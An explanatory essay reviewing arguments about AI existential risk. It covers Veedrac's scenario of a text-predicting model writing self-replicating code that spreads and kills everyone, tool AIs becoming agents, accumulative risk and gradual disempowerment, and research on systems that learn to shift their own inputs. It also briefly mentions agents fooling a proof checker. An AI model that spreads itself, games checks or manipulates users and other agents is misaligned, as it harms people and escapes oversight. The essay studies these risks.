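*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a LessWrong post by Veedrac, applies the argument to a language model that is as unlike an agent as Veedrac could make it. The model only predicts text. It has no wants, keeps no memory between answers, and gets the equivalent of about ten seconds' thought for each. It has no information about the date or which computer it runs on. *Optimality* here means how close something comes to the best possible answer. Veedrac points out that a nuclear weapon has a lot of optimality for its purpose but isn't an agent.

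Suppose a user asks the model how to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all the code. The model can write this program without having any ambitions, as long as it recognises that language models can turn ideas into simple programs and that this could produce a lot of paperclips.

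The user reads the program and doesn't run it. If the user had run it, Veedrac writes, it might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. Or one copy of the model might have detected that the separate attempts were badly coordinated and written code to coordinate them. In that last case, the programs multiply across the local computers until one branch begins to store its results in a database, outperforms the rest and shuts them down. The model itself gets no cleverer, but the system around it keeps improving and eventually kills everyone.

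*Tools want to become agents* (2014) contains an earlier version of the idea. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the owner's resources, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. Veedrac also credits the outcome pump, but says that Yudkowsky was writing about a system that searches for the best outcome. In Veedrac's scenario, the search took place during training, when it couldn't hurt anyone, and the model doesn't search when it answers.

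One critic complained in the comments that the essay reads more like a story than an argument. As an argument, it needs roughly these premises:

1. Training a system to give good answers to many questions also makes it good at questions that nobody trained it on.
2. For some innocent requests, one of the best answers is dangerous.
3. The system can find that answer, and its training doesn't count the danger against it.
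4. Somebody acts on the answer.
5. People can't stop or reverse what follows.

The paperclip program is dangerous because it creates an agent. Veedrac later describes dangerous knowledge that doesn't have to involve an agent. The user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, and the model helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology. They now have a machine that could kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong instructions, so they abandon the factory and use the model to improve ordinary computers. This makes AI cheaper to build, and someone else builds the AI that kills everyone.

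### Whether the best answers are dangerous

General training carries over to new questions, and by 2026 language models were solving problems that specialists had failed to solve. A commenter objected that "general optimality" is a fake concept, since no program can compress every possible book. That is true of a library containing every possible string of letters, but people's questions are far from random, so a system can get better at many of them at once.

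It is harder to show that the best answers are dangerous. Another commenter gave the example of measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom, which might take dangerous technology but produces only a harmless number on paper. The reply was that the result is harmless because a number leaves little room for anything else. If the answer could be any program, the shortest one that would get the measurement made might be very dangerous. According to a third comment, extreme results tend to be bad for people because human life depends on keeping a huge number of conditions, such as the oxygen in the air, within narrow limits, and pushing one thing to an extreme usually changes others too.

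This makes it plausible that a wide enough search will include dangerous options, but to be chosen they also have to score higher than the safe ones. Someone who needs 10,000 paperclips by tomorrow can order them. A self-improving swarm of programs scores better only if the user wants as many as possible and doesn't mind how they are obtained. Veedrac's user does ask for "lots", and then for a better way, but many real requests have a point at which the answer is good enough.

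Training can also penalise dangerous answers. One commenter expected human raters to discourage a model from writing programs that call that model, and companies now train models to refuse some harmful requests. This works for dangers that somebody has foreseen. But in Veedrac's imagined example, a model told that it may not call itself recommends calling a different model, much as the outcome pump switches from the explosion to the window.

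### Whether anyone would run the program

Veedrac admits that the true ending, in which the user doesn't run the program, could suggest that systems like the story's model are much safer than agents. An intelligent agent that wanted the program run would make it hard for the user to refuse, whereas the model wrote the program and then did nothing more.

However, a safeguard that depends on everyone refusing is weak if thousands of people get similar answers. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* mentioned a tool that already let people operate a computer in plain English through GPT-3, and predicted that "someone is going to run that code". The reply was that GPT-3's code posed no existential risk, and that it would be a shame if readers learned only to avoid running code from neural networks, since text can affect the world in many other ways. But the commenter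 was right about people's habits, as programmers now routinely let coding agents run their own code, and reading every line seems less worthwhile as the agents improve.

The least supported premise is that people couldn't stop what followed. Veedrac's story depends on a fixed model, limited to ten seconds of thought at a time, organising itself into something far more capable within minutes. Companies achieve a lot through organisation, and ideas can spread between programs, as they did when mathematics agents copied one another's trick for fooling a proof checker. But neither example comes close to what happens in the story. A swarm of mediocre programs might make the same mistakes thousands of times, and it would still need computers that somebody could turn off.

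### Knowledge that is dangerous in anyone's hands

Optimisation can produce dangerous knowledge without a self-improving swarm, and there is now a real, milder example. In a joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI reported that each had come across weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help to keep internet traffic secure. Their researchers were trying out models that neither company had released. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

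OpenAI and Anthropic also say the weaknesses don't immediately threaten the public. Neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected, or whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The findings are separate from Anthropic's published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

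The case supports Veedrac's claim that an answer can be dangerous whatever produced it. A description of how to attack a widely used code is equally useful to a thief whether a person, an agent or a text predictor wrote it. The companies haven't explained how the models worked, so agents may have done the research, but withholding the methods would make sense either way.

This case differs from the factory story because the researchers were testing the models' cryptographic abilities on purpose, so they were ready for a dangerous answer and could keep it secret. It also has a remedy, because the US post-quantum standards use different mathematics, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. If the dangerous knowledge were how to make a pathogen, nobody could replace the human body in the same way. Secrecy may also only delay the danger, since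 the companies themselves warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Dangerous knowledge may also make later agents more dangerous. *llms as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as planners don't threaten humanity directly but would speed things up once agents arrived. One might conclude that governments should restrict agents and leave the tools alone. The post also considers the opposite policy of developing agents sooner and planning tools more slowly, so that the first powerful agents have fewer ready-made plans to use. That would be risky because it brings forward the systems that most people in the debate fear most.

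### Whether optimisation and agency are separate

A reader summarised Veedrac's view as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. Veedrac's critic in the comments replied that this is clearly false under any reasonable definition of the terms. People have to think while carrying out a plan as well as while making it. Someone driving across a city doesn't decide every turn of the wheel before leaving home. If good results depend on reacting to events, a system that can't act will often produce worse plans, and improving it may mean making it more of an agent.

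Veedrac answered that the story doesn't require a complete plan in advance. The model produces one step at a time, and being able to think of a good next step is different from wanting somebody to take it, or taking it. Veedrac also described agency as a way of using power more than a source of it. A dog is an agent, but that alone doesn't make it dangerous. The critic conceded that they hadn't read the essay particularly carefully but thought their concerns still applied.

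Some of this disagreement is about two meanings of "optimise", which *Selection vs Control* distinguishes. A selection process can compare many options before choosing one, as route software does with possible routes. A controller has to act in a world that it can't rewind, as a driver does in traffic. Veedrac is mainly interested in how good the selected answer is, and the critic in how well a system can control events as they happen. Selecting one excellent answer takes no agency, so Veedrac is right about the cryptography case, where a single page of mathematics could do the damage. The critic is right about running a company or seizing control of a country, which would require repeatedly adjusting to what other people do. Most ways of taking over would also require this, so someone or something would still have to act as an agent.

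Veedrac predicts that all dangerous models will eventually kill people through agents, because few other things could destroy humanity so reliably. But Veedrac rejects the idea that a model is safe as long as it isn't an agent and has no goal of becoming one.

### Why companies turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that a tool might be safer than an agent, but people will turn tools into agents anyway because agents are worth more.

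The economic part of the argument is that the faster a program gets, the more its owner gains by removing human checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Removing the person cuts the total from 60 minutes to 50. If the program becomes ten times faster, removing the person cuts the total from 15 minutes to 5, making the process three times as fast. Gwern's own example is high-speed share trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't. Human checking may also get worse as the program improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, players at first improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 more and more defeats came from human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

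The second part of Gwern's argument, about intelligence, is that a system learns more when it can choose its own data, run experiments and use outside resources. AlphaGo first learned by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after it had played against itself. Gwern also gives a simple proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when only giving advice is best, and it leaves out any harm the agent does while learning.

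Language models at first fit this second part poorly. By 2023 they were far more general than many people had expected from systems with so little agency, and most of their knowledge came from predicting a fixed collection of text. Gwern answers that the text was written by people, who are agents, so a model that predicts it well learns to imitate agents.

Events since 2025 have supported the economic part of Gwern's argument. Companies now sell agents that translate huge programs and do people's shopping. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that laboratories build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. The page belongs to a campaign against superhuman AI, but the companies' own products support its explanation. The remaining objection is that competition may produce many agents with narrow powers before it produces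 one with broad powers. Trading programs are among the most autonomous in use, yet their owners limit them to a small set of actions.

Recommenders have already gone through part of this change, since no human editor approves each item in a large feed. Gwern mentions that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which could account for a recommendation's later effects. In a 2019 talk, its lead author called the new system YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

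Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model example of a tool, may be less passive than it looks. Gwern calls it a "secret agent" because drivers act on its routes and change the traffic, while Google presumably tests different versions and keeps those that people use more. On this account, the agent is the whole system of software, company and drivers, and the label fits a recommendation feed at least as well.

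### What carries over to a recommender

Unlike the paperclip model, which could write anything, an ordinary recommender can only choose from what people have already made. It can show a dangerous video to millions, but it can't discover a flaw in cryptography that no uploader knows about, and users' computers don't run the videos as programs. Both of Veedrac's routes are therefore mostly unavailable to it.

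A feed can still arrange ten clips from a catalogue of a million in about 10⁶⁰ ways. But adding more options of the same sort doesn't make the best one much more extreme. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 options will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a billion, a million times as many, only about 6.1. The explosion scored higher than the firefighters' rescue because it was a different kind of event, which moved the mother much further than any rescue could. A catalogue of ordinary clips may contain nothing comparable.

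The catalogue also changes, because people who want viewers study what the feed promotes and make more of it. Together, the feed and the uploaders search well beyond the existing clips, but only as fast as people can make videos. An uploader may also refuse to make something appalling, even if it would attract viewers.

The user's role is less reassuring, because the viewer who is supposed to check the output is also the person it affects. Veedrac's user could read the program and decide not to run it, but a clip affects people while they watch it. X gives reports a negative weight, so its report button is a little like the outcome pump's Regret Button. A system that avoids reports may favour harmless posts, or it may favour posts whose harm people don't notice or don't blame on the post.

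A recommender that could generate its own clips would no longer be limited to the catalogue. It could make a thousand versions of a speech, learn which one works best on a particular viewer, and make new versions from that one, with no uploader to object. It could output almost anything that fits on a screen, and that kind of freedom made the program in the wood example more dangerous than the number. However, a score based on watch time would still favour gripping clips. A design for nanotechnology would be a poor way to keep someone watching, so the recommender would be unlikely to produce one. The more plausible danger is a clip that holds people's attention or persuades them better than anything a human would have made, and nobody knows how much stronger than existing videos it could be.

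A generating recommender whose customers were software agents would be closer to Veedrac's story, because an agent can act on text as soon as it reads it. Suppose the recommender's score depended on whether shopping agents completed a purchase. The highest-scoring output might be text that made the agents buy whatever it recommended, or send other agents to do the same. The recommender could find that text by trial and error, without a plan or desire of its own, and the agents might act on it before any person had read it.

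## The case that catastrophe needs no takeover

Supporters of the fourth position think it is the wrong question to ask whether a recommender that tricks shopping agents could go on to seize control. They expect many smaller harms to leave society unable to cope with a disaster, such as a pandemic or a war, that it would once have survived. The recommender needn't have planned the disaster or contributed to it directly. On this view, a feed's reach matters at least as much as its capability, and some of the arguments apply to the feeds people already use.

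### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine turning the planet into paperclips. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

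The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Their disagreement is partly about wording, because the triggering event in Kasirzadeh's account would also be a decisive moment. But someone who looked only at that moment would miss most of the causes.

Her main example is an imagined world in 2040. AI assistants built into recommenders constantly pressure people and adapt to each person's responses. Faked videos are so common that rational public debate has become almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse and riots spread. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order together, and governments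 are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Recommenders are only one contributor to this collapse, and removing them might not prevent it.

### From a feed to a failed response

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim. They argue that existing AI could be an existential risk factor, much like a war between great powers, which could push countries to develop or use nuclear or biological weapons. With a pandemic as the shock, one of their paths from a feed to disaster looks like this:

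1. A company trains a feed to increase engagement, and the feed promotes posts that make people angry.
2. Voters become more polarised, and false claims spread more easily.
3. Elected representatives refuse to compromise, so they fail to pass laws that would prepare the country for a pandemic.
4. People lose trust in the government and its health advice.
5. A dangerous virus arrives, and too many people refuse to isolate, wear masks or get vaccinated.
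6. The outbreak does damage from which civilisation never recovers.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the earlier steps make the last one more likely, not that it will follow. How much more likely depends on how close a society already is to a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that each case of a disease would infect three people if nobody had a vaccine, and that vaccination prevents 90% of infections. Then:

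new cases per case = 3 × (1 − 0.9 × share vaccinated)

The table shows what happens to an outbreak of 1,000 cases if nothing else changes.

| Share vaccinated | New cases per case | Cases in the tenth round of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.44 | Under 1 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 4 |
| 75% | 0.98 | About 780 |
| 70% | 1.11 | About 2,800 |

If distrust cuts vaccination from 75% to 70%, a shrinking outbreak becomes a growing one. A fall from 95% to 90% makes little difference. Feeds that slightly reduce trust could therefore be very dangerous or almost harmless, depending on a country's starting vaccination rate. Kasirzadeh relies on such thresholds but doesn't estimate where they are.

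### Persuasion tools

In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labels speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) describes a more specific mechanism. He lists six tools that could improve before AGI arrives. *Analysers* test and target propaganda, *feeders* choose what news people see, chatbots talk to people directly, and *coaches* advise someone on how to persuade another person. The other two are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs designed to make an AI switch sides. Recommenders are feeders, and Kokotajlo worries less about fake news in them than about selective and biased reporting, which is harder to notice. Someone who reads ten accurate articles that all point the same way may believe they reached the conclusion on their own.

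Political and religious movements could use these tools to win converts and keep members loyal. Larger movements have more money and data, so their tools would probably be better. Kokotajlo thought this would probably lead to fewer, stronger ideologies. A reader replied that the number might stay the same while each ideology became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo conceded that he might have been wrong to emphasise the number.

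A small advantage could have a large effect. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a tool that makes a movement's ideas spread 10% better. If the advantage applied to each round of sharing, the ideas would reach 2.6 times as many people after ten rounds as without it, and 117 times as many after fifty. In practice, the movement would run out of new people to reach, or its rivals would get the same tool.

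Kokotajlo nevertheless expects public reasoning to get worse only gradually and moderately, because he thinks persuasion tools will improve slowly and defences will improve too. He still thinks this matters because a society that is worse at solving problems in general will be worse at dealing with advanced AI and more prone to war and terrorism. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. His historical evidence is thin. He mentions suggestions that the printing press helped to cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped totalitarian movements, but he doesn't examine either claim.

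*Persuasion Tools* is subtitled "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" on LessWrong, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's version has "takeoff" instead of "AGI". A reader objected that the essay describes a risk factor, or a way for some people to gain power over others, rather than what most people mean by an AI takeover. Kokotajlo agreed that the phrase was a mistake in retrospect. He added that if people used a persuasion tool on themselves and then conquered the world for the goals it had given them, this would be an unusual kind of AI takeover.

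Persuasion could do permanent damage without a collapse. Another reader pointed out that if people's values changed, later generations might see no reason to change them back. But a feed that maximises watch time isn't designed to spread a particular doctrine, and will show competing doctrines to different audiences. Kokotajlo's mechanism therefore requires someone to choose the message, such as the feed's owner, a government or a movement that learns what the feed promotes.

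### Crowding out graver dangers

Feeds could also weaken a society without spreading falsehoods or changing anyone's beliefs. Hoang argues that recommenders are major risk factors because they draw the attention of billions of people, including the most talented, away from the world's most pressing problems. He says that if everybody were following political scandals during a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, the chance of controlling it would be far lower.

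This argument depends on what people would pay attention to without the feed. Newspapers and television covered scandals long before recommenders existed, and a feed can also spread a health warning quickly. Hoang mentions that Bill Gates published several YouTube videos a week during the COVID-19 pandemic, and takes this as a sign of how much Gates valued good information. Serious problems can also compete with one another for attention. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite writers who feared that COVID-19 was distracting governments from climate change and nuclear weapons.

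*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems allocate public resources according to how prominent each issue is. It argues that the problem goes beyond misplaced attention. Once software makes these decisions quickly, human deliberation looks like a wasteful delay, so institutions cut it out. If so, a better news feed wouldn't restore people's influence.

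### Gradual disempowerment

The idea that people could lose their influence in this way comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). Companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, so both have to take some account of what people want. If AI did most of the work, they would have less reason to. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the argument, AI replaces people in jobs and economic decisions, AI-generated material changes how culture evolves, and governments come to rely on an efficient AI-run bureaucracy with little democratic participation. Eventually institutions no longer serve human interests, and the change is effectively irreversible.

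Unlike Kasirzadeh's account, this one doesn't need a triggering event. The power could stay on and the economy could keep growing. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar scenario that Bostrom described in 2002, in which evolutionary development slowly erodes humanity's core values.

Recommenders matter most for the cultural part of the argument. Suppose clips made by AI keep viewers watching slightly longer than clips made by people. A feed that maximises watch time will promote them, so human video makers will earn less and some will stop. Over time, without any system needing to seek power, software will produce more of what shapes people's tastes, though each viewer may be happy with the next clip.

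*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, looks for disempowerment on a smaller scale. It counts deferring to AI as disempowering if, for example, this leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that aren't authentically their own. It doesn't treat reliance as harmful in itself, since a driver who follows a satnav's directions defers to software without losing anything important. The study connects these effects to gradual disempowerment through competition. If teams of people and AI are more efficient than people working alone but express different values, important work could drift away from what people value.

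### When people supply the agency

These arguments don't require anyone to intend harm. In a response to Carlsmith posted online in 2025, a writer adds human malice and institutional failure. The writer argues that if a system lacks the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith's conditions require, people could supply them. In the writer's version of the paperclip story, the AI carries out tasks superbly but can't plan a route to power. A person makes the plans, guides the AI through the difficult decisions and hides what the AI is doing. Everyone else could end up as powerless as if the AI had planned everything.

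The closest historical example in the essay is Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. People planned the attack, and the program had no goals of its own. A government could use the persuader from the earlier comparison of five systems in the same way. Harm could also come from institutional failure, without any plot. For example, a regulator might see that a feed was damaging public trust but have no legal power to change it.

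One objection is that the person and the AI together meet all of Carlsmith's conditions, so the example only confirms his argument. The reply is that the person's involvement affects how others might prevent the disaster. People who direct an AI have to communicate and move resources, which investigators may detect, and one person can direct only a limited number of systems. But those limits also make it harder for a small group to keep power permanently, and the catastrophe is existential only if they do.

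This scenario only partly fits the fourth position. It doesn't require an AI takeover, but it does involve people taking over, and it could happen suddenly enough to be decisive in Kasirzadeh's sense.

### Whether a risk factor is enough

Critics can object that a risk factor isn't an existential risk, and that nearly everything is a risk factor. Poor schools and bitter elections, for example, make a society worse at solving problems. Classifying feeds as a risk factor therefore conveys very little unless someone estimates the size of the effect.

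Even a small effect from feeds could matter if it worsens a large danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century. If feeds made societies slightly worse at preventing it and raised the chance to 10.1%, they would add as much danger as a separate threat with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation. The 10.1% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. It could be below 10%, since feeds can also help people learn about dangers and organise against them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so their paper doesn't show whether the overall effect is harmful.

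Feeds do differ from poor schools in that a few companies control them. Changing a handful of ranking formulas would affect billions of people, so even a modest risk factor might be worth reducing if the change were cheap.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses people who accept that AI could cause a slow-moving disaster but think this makes existential risk less of a priority. In their view, AI is dangerous mainly in combination with human failings and is more likely to cause serious harm than to end civilisation. This is compatible with the accumulative hypothesis, under which the worst outcome need not be the most likely one.

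Civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived, which is another reason for doubt. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach every country, but it only partly supports her case, because countries recovered and the same connections let them share research and vaccines.

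### Long chains of causes

Another weakness of the six-step path above is that all six steps must happen. If the first step has a 50% chance, and each later step has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a probability of about 1.6%. Even at 70% a step, it is only 12%. A defender can answer that there are many such paths. Twenty independent paths with a probability of 1.6% each would give a 27% chance that at least one led to disaster. But these paths aren't independent, because if feeds don't polarise people much, every path that begins with polarisation becomes less likely.

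Kasirzadeh treats the complexity of her model as an advantage because it gives governments a reason to monitor how harms combine. She recommends computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis, and acknowledges that researchers still need to find reliable warning signs. Monitoring would be useful, but her reply doesn't show that the predicted harms will build up.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why evidence of accumulative harm is hard to get. A dangerous answer from a chatbot leaves a record that people can inspect, but a slow loss of independent judgement may not. Causes are also hard to separate. If someone becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both may be true. An average can hide harm to one group,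 but checking many small groups can produce false alarms.

Li and colleagues say that these difficulties aren't evidence that the risk is absent, but also warn against assuming that repeated use is harmful. They want researchers to name a particular bad outcome and follow people over time to see whether AI use leads to it. For feeds, the case depends heavily on how large the measured effects on beliefs and trust turn out to be.

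### Whether people adapt

Jedlička's main objection is that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He says that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in practice people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can choose to walk through or not.

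He slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more of it. The question is whether society repairs itself faster than the damage builds up. A simple model makes this clearer:

damage next year = damage this year + new damage − repair rate × damage this year

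Suppose that complete collapse is 100 points of damage, that AI adds 2 points a year, and that institutions repair 10% of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 20 points, because 10% of 20 is 2. If the repair rate falls to 1%, the damage would level off only at 200 points, so society collapses first. In this model, steady harm leads to catastrophe only if it also weakens the institutions that repair it, for example by making voters distrust the journalists and officials who would expose the problem.

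People may also notice a problem and still be unable to fix it. A newspaper that refused to use AI might lose readers to one that did, even if both editors disliked where this was leading. Laws can change those incentives, but only while the people who want such laws can still influence governments. Resistance can also be dangerous. Jedlička's criticism gives reason to doubt a smooth decline, but he also expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

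### What would count against the accumulative view

Kasirzadeh's view is hard to test unless its supporters say in advance what should get worse, and by when. Her 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast, so a calm 2040 wouldn't refute her view. Surviving one pandemic wouldn't refute it either, since the next shock could be worse.

If feeds are weakening institutions, places that rely heavily on feeds should take longer to recover from comparable shocks, such as a disease outbreak, a disputed election or a failed bank. Researchers could test this by tracking how long public trust and basic services take to return to their previous levels. If recovery did not slow over a decade in which people spent more time on feeds, the view would lose much of its support. Long experiments that changed the feeds of whole communities would test the first steps of the argument more directly.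 If they found no lasting effect on trust, polarisation or cooperation, the proposed causal chain from feeds to a failed pandemic response would fail at an early step.

Gradual disempowerment needs a different test, because it can happen while everything appears to work. If people kept their influence as AI did more of the work, that would be evidence against it. For instance, voters who had lost their jobs to AI might still persuade governments to tax the companies that replaced them and share out the money.

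## Whether training rewards changing users

Most of the dangers described so far would be greater if a recommender's training rewarded it for changing its users, and not only for finding things they already like. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known claim that it does in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping AI under control. He argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to look for items the user already likes, because it can then show them things they are likely to click on. He says that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

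The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes this passage and accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but doubts that existing ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it might be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. The post also distinguishes changing people's preferences from giving them information. Someone who watches twenty videos from a newly discovered cookery channel may have liked cookery all along.

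A more basic objection, raised in the 2021 debate about YouTube, is that training doesn't reward a model for influencing users, because engineers score it by how well it predicts past data, which it can't affect. This is correct for a single round of training on a fixed set of records. But companies keep retraining their feeds on people's responses to earlier recommendations, so the new training data includes the effects of those recommendations on users.

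### When a worse forecast scores better

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this cycle. It calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts, as a self-fulfilling prophecy does. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that a model's predictions are performative whenever they concern people. Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to influence the outcome, as when doctors predict an illness to prevent it.

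Ordinary training looks for the model settings, θ, that give the lowest average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with D(θ), the data that appear once people have reacted to a model with those settings. The quantity to minimise is then the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have lower error on the data this model has produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce. A stable model and an optimal model can make different forecasts.

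Suppose a feed forecasts the fraction t of viewers who will click on a clip, and displays the clip more prominently when the forecast is higher. With invented figures, the real click rate is

r = 0.2 + 0.5t

The feed's score is the squared error, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. Its average loss is

r(1 − r) + (r − t)²

The term r(1 − r) is the uncertainty about individual viewers, which remains even when the forecast of the overall rate is perfect. The term (r − t)² is the penalty for getting the rate wrong.

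As with the diet videos, repeated retraining moves the forecast to a fixed point. Starting from 0, it rises to 0.2, then 0.3, and settles at 0.4. But substituting the formula for r into the loss gives 0.2 + 0.1t, which is lowest when t = 0.

| Forecast | Real click rate | Uncertainty about viewers | Penalty for wrong rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
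| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

A forecast of 0 is wrong, since one viewer in five still clicks, but it scores better than the perfectly accurate forecast of 0.4 because burying the clip has made viewers easier to predict.

Retraining alone would never find this solution. It fits the forecast to the latest click rate, which moves the forecast away from 0 even if it starts there. A company would find the solution by trying several forecasts, waiting for people to react to each, and keeping the one with the lowest loss. The objection about past data therefore applies to retraining but not to this kind of search.

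The example also shows a gap in Russell's argument. Making people more predictable helps a system that maximises clicks only if they click more as a result. In the example, a system scored on accuracy does best by making people click less. If it were scored on the number of clicks, the same search would choose t = 1 and a click rate of 0.7.

Perdomo and colleagues' own example, a biased coin, comes closer to Russell's point about extremism. Imagine two groups of viewers, one of which clicks on a political clip 70% of the time and the other 30%, and suppose that forecasting a wider gap widens the real one. The forecasts are 0.5 + θ for one group and 0.5 − θ for the other. If μ is each group's natural distance from 50% and ε is the strength of the influence, then

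stable forecast: θ = μ / (1 − ε)

optimal forecast: θ = μ / (1 − 2ε)

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining settles on forecasts of 75% and 25%, which are accurate and have a loss of 0.188. The optimal forecasts are 83% and 17%, which have a loss of 0.183 even though the real rates are then 77% and 23%. Exaggerating the difference between the groups lowers the loss because it moves their real rates further apart.

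Retraining doesn't always settle, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does for well-behaved measures of error if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in people's behaviour. In the click example, each round halves the distance to 0.4. If every extra point in the forecast added more than a point to the real rate, the forecasts would move further from the balance point each round. A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions of the result, including one in which people lose trust in an inaccurate forecaster. This loss of trust may be a weak safeguard for a feed, because users rarely see its forecasts.

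### Two tests for hidden incentives

Whether a system exploits its influence depends on how it learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) set out to test this directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm alters its future inputs because drivers brake and avoid the crashes it predicted.

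Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise a system's score. They call it *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. A system may still fail to act on a revealed incentive because the task is too hard. To rule this out, they built two "unit tests" simple enough that a system should act on any revealed incentive.

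In the prediction test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0. The intended answer is 0 for each. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness on the next step. Suppose each number has a variance of 1. A program that always predicts 0 for both has an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2. A program that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its loss on that number but eliminates its loss on the other, for a total of about 1.25. A program fails the test if it does this.

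The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more on the current move but reduces the reward on the next move by one point. A program that always defects gets −½ a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the programs to maximize only the current reward, so they should defect. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it shows that a program is pursuing later rewards that its designers meant it to ignore.

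Programs that used ordinary learning methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then varies the training settings slightly. The scoring stayed the same, but the programs now often failed both tests. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to contain an unusual copy that had made its own future easier and would survive the comparison. Shorter intervals also increased failures because selection happened more often.

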